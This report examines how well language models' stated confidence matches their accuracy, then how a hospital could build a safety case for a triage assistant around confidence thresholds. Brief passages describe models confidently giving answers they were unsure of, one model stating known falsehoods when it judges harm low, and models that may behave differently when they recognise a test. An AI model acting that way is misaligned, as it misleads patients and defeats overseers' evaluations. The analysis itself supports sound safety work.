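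On 77% of the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It repeated the same answer more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% compared with 52%). Telling mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers to 28%.

Some of the agreement between samples came from the order of the options. In a separate test of 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option, whatever its letter, in every order for only 56% of the questions. If every sample uses the same order, a preference for certain letters can look like confidence in the answer.

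Ding also gave the science questions to three Claude models. Opus 4.7's answers were the most consistent across samples, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 48 questions, with 10 samples for each, so Sonnet's lead in accuracy, 63% to 58%, amounts to about two questions. Ding suspects that post-training makes a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, but this test can't confirm it.

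Models from different companies also shared mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. Even so, getting the same answer from a second company's model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers to 22 of them on criteria that included consistency and openness about uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, but several chatbots stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. Those answers needed a caveat about where or when the information applied more than they needed a confidence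 percentage.

### Possible reasons for the differences

Because the companies disclose so little about training, outsiders can check which explanations fit these test results but cannot establish why one company's models guess more or state better-calibrated percentages than another's. Google, for example, did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count, architecture or training methods.

Model size doesn't explain very well how often models guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed less than the larger Opus 4.1, and Artificial Analysis found in 2025 that larger models recalled more facts but weren't always more reliable. Size better explains the confidence percentages that models state, although a company's large and small models may also differ in their training data, rewards and amount of reasoning.

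Post-training is a more likely reason for sudden changes like Gemini's. Open model families already diverge at that stage, and a reward that scores a wrong answer below "I don't know" could quickly make a model decline to answer more often. Companies also have a new incentive to use such a reward. Kalai and colleagues argued that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, but Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It is unknown whether Google trained Gemini 4 this way. If it did, the model's low hallucination rate might not carry over to questions unlike those in training.

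Anthropic has said more about its aims. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives and lists calibration as part of honesty. But in its own tests of the later Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These statements concern honesty and abstention, and include no calibration figures that outsiders could compare between companies.

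Reasoning effort may explain some differences in stated confidence, given the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. It had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's net score on AA-Omniscience, which was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. Still, the autumn 2026 rates are for Claude and GPT models at maximum effort but Gemini models at high effort, so effort could account for part of the gap.

The answers users see also depend on the instructions and software around the model. Artificial Analysis tells models to decline when unsure, whereas a company that builds a chatbot might tell it always to be helpful. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knows are false, if it judges the harm low. Some products also switch between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system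 passed about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so the published results partly describe Opus 4.8. A company could therefore change how often its product admits ignorance without retraining the model.

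## What a safety case can rest on a model's confidence

Before a hospital lets a language model advise patients without a clinician, someone has to argue that this is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument for this, backed by evidence. Nuclear power and aviation companies already write safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could too. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

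Take a medical triage assistant that reads a patient's message and chooses between emergency care, an appointment today, a routine appointment and self-care. If its confidence is above 95%, it sends the advice straight to the patient. Otherwise it refers the case to a clinician. Its safety case would have four parts:

| Part | Triage example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the assistant acts alone, it chooses the wrong level of care in at most 1% of cases |
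| Argument | It acts alone only above 95% confidence, errors are rare there, and clinicians handle the rest |
| Evidence | Results on the hospital's own cases, which clinicians have labeled |
| Conditions of use | The patients, the task and the exact system that the evidence covers |

Suppose a hospital lets an assistant act alone when its confidence is above 95%. Good calibration alone would not show that this is safe. If the assistant's confidence averages 97% in those cases and is perfectly calibrated, it will still be wrong about 300 times in 10,000. The cut-off only determines which cases the assistant handles alone, so the hospital has to decide how many errors it can accept and then measure the error rate above the cut-off.

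### Where confidence enters

In a safety case, a model's confidence can determine when the model should abstain, when it should hand off to a person, and when it may act alone. The safety case can also rely on the model's statements about itself, such as "I checked for drug interactions."

Abstaining is safe only if someone else then helps the patient. Referral provides that help, but the assistant's suggestion may sway the clinician. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and to double-check right answers that sound hesitant. Automatic action needs the strongest evidence, because nobody checks the answer before it reaches the patient.

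Self-reports are the weakest support for a safety case. A model's statement that it checked something isn't evidence that it did. A hospital can use such a report as a reason to look more closely, but shouldn't skip a check because of one.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that overconfident mistakes pass from one model to the next when several work in sequence. Suppose one model summarizes the patient's message correctly 95% of the time, and a second chooses the right advice 95% of the time when the summary is correct. If a wrong summary always leads to wrong advice, the patient gets the right advice only about 90% of the time. The second model's confidence can't reflect this lower rate if that model assumes the summary is correct, so the hospital should test the whole chain.

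### What the evidence has to cover

The conditions of use, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, should be specific enough that anyone can tell when they no longer hold. For the triage assistant, the hospital has to show that its evidence matches the system in use on six points:

1. The reading of confidence. The answer probability for the level of care and a percentage that the model states can differ widely on the same case, so the safety case must specify which one has to exceed 95%.
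2. The model version, including any fine-tuning. A name that the vendor can later point to a different model is not enough.
3. The precision of the weights, along with the software and batch settings.
4. The prompt format, including the chat template, the hospital's instructions and whether the model reasons before answering.
5. The domain, such as new symptoms but not questions about existing prescriptions.
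6. The population, including patients' ages and languages and how ill they tend to be.

The hospital can't simply rely on the model developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a developer might exclude from the scope of its safety case.

### How much 300 cases can show

Suppose clinicians review 300 independent cases in which the assistant was more than 95% confident, and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

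$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (This 95% is how often such a bound holds and is unrelated to the assistant's cut-off.) A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases.

Even one error would break the 1% claim:

| Errors in 300 cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
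|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

This is a hard test for a good system to pass. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If the hospital used 1,000 cases, it could accept up to four errors, and the assistant's chance of passing would double to 44%.

Only cases above the cut-off count toward the 300. If the assistant is confident enough to act alone for 40% of patients, the hospital needs about 750 labeled cases to get that many. The 300 cases also have to be independent. Three hundred messages from one week of a flu outbreak would provide much less information than 300 spread over a year.

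A conformal threshold needs a similar allowance for chance. The assistant could produce a set of plausible levels of care and act alone only when the set contains a single level. If the hospital fits the threshold on 200 cases and aims for 90% coverage, the actual coverage will vary from one fitting to another with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{202}}\approx0.021$$

or two percentage points. In nine fittings out of ten, it will be between roughly 86% and 93%. Halving that spread takes four times as many cases. Because coverage is an average, it may also be lower among the patients for whom the assistant acts alone.

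### Errors that an average can hide

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be seriously overconfident in the cases that matter most. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 messages and is perfectly calibrated on 9,000 of them. On the other 1,000, its confidence averages 98%, but it is right only 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, which looks excellent. If those 1,000 are the only cases above the cut-off, the assistant will give 100 patients the wrong advice, rather than the 20 its confidence implied. The safety case should therefore report the error rate above the cut-off separately.

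That error rate can hide differences between groups of patients. Salem and colleagues fitted thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 10%, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions. They then tested the thresholds on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. The test's design partly caused this, because they had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence. But when they used a different model's confidence instead, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials.

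A hospital would face the same problem if its easier cases moved to another service. In the experiment, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions mostly fixed the problem. Salem and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method with several levels of groups. They found that a single stricter threshold protected the groups about as well when the model answered the same number of questions under both methods, so much of the safety came from answering fewer questions.

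A sample of this size will probably miss rare catastrophic errors. If one confident answer in 10,000 tells a patient with a ruptured artery to rest at home, a sample of 300 cases has a 97% chance of including no such error. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without such an error. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective for frontier AI, a chance below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, would be much harder to demonstrate this way. For dangers like these, the hospital needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a fixed rule that sends every report of chest pain to a clinician.

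### Changes that reopen the evidence

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document, which should state in advance which changes require an update. For the triage assistant, these would include:

| Change | Why the old evidence may fail | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An old threshold can fail while accuracy hardly moves | Rerun the held-out cases, refit the threshold and test it on separate cases |
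| New model release | Confidence can change sharply within one model family | Repeat the full evaluation, as for a new system |
| Quantization | Rounding shifts the scores | Refit and retest at the precision in use |
| New prompt or chat format | Confidence can rise or fall with the format | Refit and retest with the exact new format |
| New population or domain | The old cases no longer represent the new ones | Collect and label new cases |

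Some changes do no damage. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a more formal prompt, the old threshold still worked. When they told the model to reason step by step, the error rate among the questions it answered rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Refitting the threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 87% under the original prompt. An operator couldn't easily have predicted which of the two changes would push the error rate over the limit.

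A new domain needs a minimum number of new labeled examples. Salem and colleagues tried to fit a threshold for Llama on science questions using only new examples. With 25 examples, no threshold qualified, because even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 11% on the error rate. With 50, Llama answered 28% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70%. Shihab and colleagues needed only 200 examples per task to restore coverage after fine-tuning, but coverage is a different guarantee, and their tasks had not changed.

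Labels also contain mistakes. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, Qwen3-4B answered 57% of the questions instead of 85%, and its error rate fell. Random mistakes make a good model look worse, so the threshold becomes stricter. But if clinicians make mistakes that the model has also learned from medical texts, the model's errors will match the labels and count as correct.

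A recheck could go as follows:

1. Keep a set of recent labeled cases out of all training and prompt writing.
2. Run them through the changed system exactly as patients will use it.
3. Compare the share of cases above 95% confidence with the old share. This needs no labels and can reveal a large shift within minutes.
4. Refit the threshold on some of the cases, then count errors above it on the others, both overall and for each important group of patients.
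5. Let the new version run silently beside the clinicians before it acts alone.

The hospital should also limit how often it repeats the test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If the hospital tests ten versions with that error rate, each on a separate set of cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

After release, someone has to keep checking the cases the assistant decided alone. Clinicians see the cases it refers to them, but they won't see its confident mistakes unless the hospital also samples the cases it didn't refer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the parts of a safety case, includes logs, monitoring and reports of drift as a type of evidence. Suppose clinicians review 100 random automatic decisions a month and raise an alarm if they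 find four or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, they would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, they would raise the alarm in 74% of months. A rise to 2% could go unnoticed for much longer.

### If the model recognizes a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and such a model might report its confidence differently in a test than with patients. The results on the 300 cases would then not show how the model behaves with patients. Researchers don't seem to have measured whether recognizing a test changes a model's confidence, and there is only indirect evidence that it could. Chat templates can raise confidence, and so can placing an answer in the model's own turn, so confidence can change with context that has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

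The hospital could look for such an effect by taking messages from real use, removing identifying details and running them again in the format of the test. A difference in confidence would be a warning, though it could come from the format rather than the model recognizing a test. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might treat both versions as tests, or neither. Reviewing a random sample of real decisions gives better evidence because it measures what the assistant did with patients.

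### Official rules on modified systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices plan for changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, according to StarFish Medical, a device engineering company.

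A predetermined change control plan works well for a threshold because the manufacturer can describe the updates in advance. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, its plan could state that the manufacturer will refit the threshold every quarter, using a given number of new cases and a fixed limit on errors. A vendor's next model is harder to describe in advance. Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, summarized in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software.

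The FDA is still deciding its approach to generative AI, and its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten proposed testing areas, including one on calibration, uncertainty and deferring to clinicians. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The FDA is also considering harm from too little or too much escalation, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A triage assistant that refers everyone would therefore not be safe by default.

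Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, and that the FDA asks how they should detect and respond to updates by the model's developer. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make that trade for other devices, and that it is still seeking advice on sample sizes. Comments on the discussion paper closed on October 19 with more than 500 submissions, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

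The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth as many. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on roughly that scale made conformal thresholds fail. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant could therefore stay far below the EU threshold and still need new evidence about the assistant's confidence.

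The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency triage, and these rules are closer to the FDA's change plans. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Neither the EU rules nor the FDA's guidance on change plans sets a numerical limit for calibration.

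### A main support or a monitored one

The case against relying on a model's confidence is that confidence depends on too many things that change. A vendor's update, a new prompt or a lower-precision number format can each make a tested cut-off unreliable, perhaps without anyone at the hospital noticing. Confidence also fails to catch the errors the model is sure about, which are the ones patients most need caught. And a figure such as "below 1%, with 95% confidence" can seem more reliable than it is. Critics have long argued that safety cases in other industries give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper on the subject, describes justifying the safety of AI systems as "still far from a settled science."

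On the other hand, few properties of a language model are as easy to check as calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each case. A few hundred labeled cases can reveal a broken threshold, and refitting the threshold doesn't require retraining the model. The hospital can also send all of the triage assistant's cases to a clinician while it gathers new evidence, so a temporary loss of calibration is manageable if there are enough clinicians to take the extra cases.

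The second argument is convincing for ordinary errors, which are common enough to count and mild enough that the hospital can make corrections after seeing a few. For these errors, a safety case can rely heavily on the model's confidence, as long as the hospital keeps the conditions of use fixed and continues to review automatic decisions. Confidence can't be the main protection against rare fatal errors, because the hospital couldn't feasibly collect a large enough sample to show that it works. Nor can it be the main protection where a model acts with no one to refer cases to, or where its operator can't tell when the model has changed.
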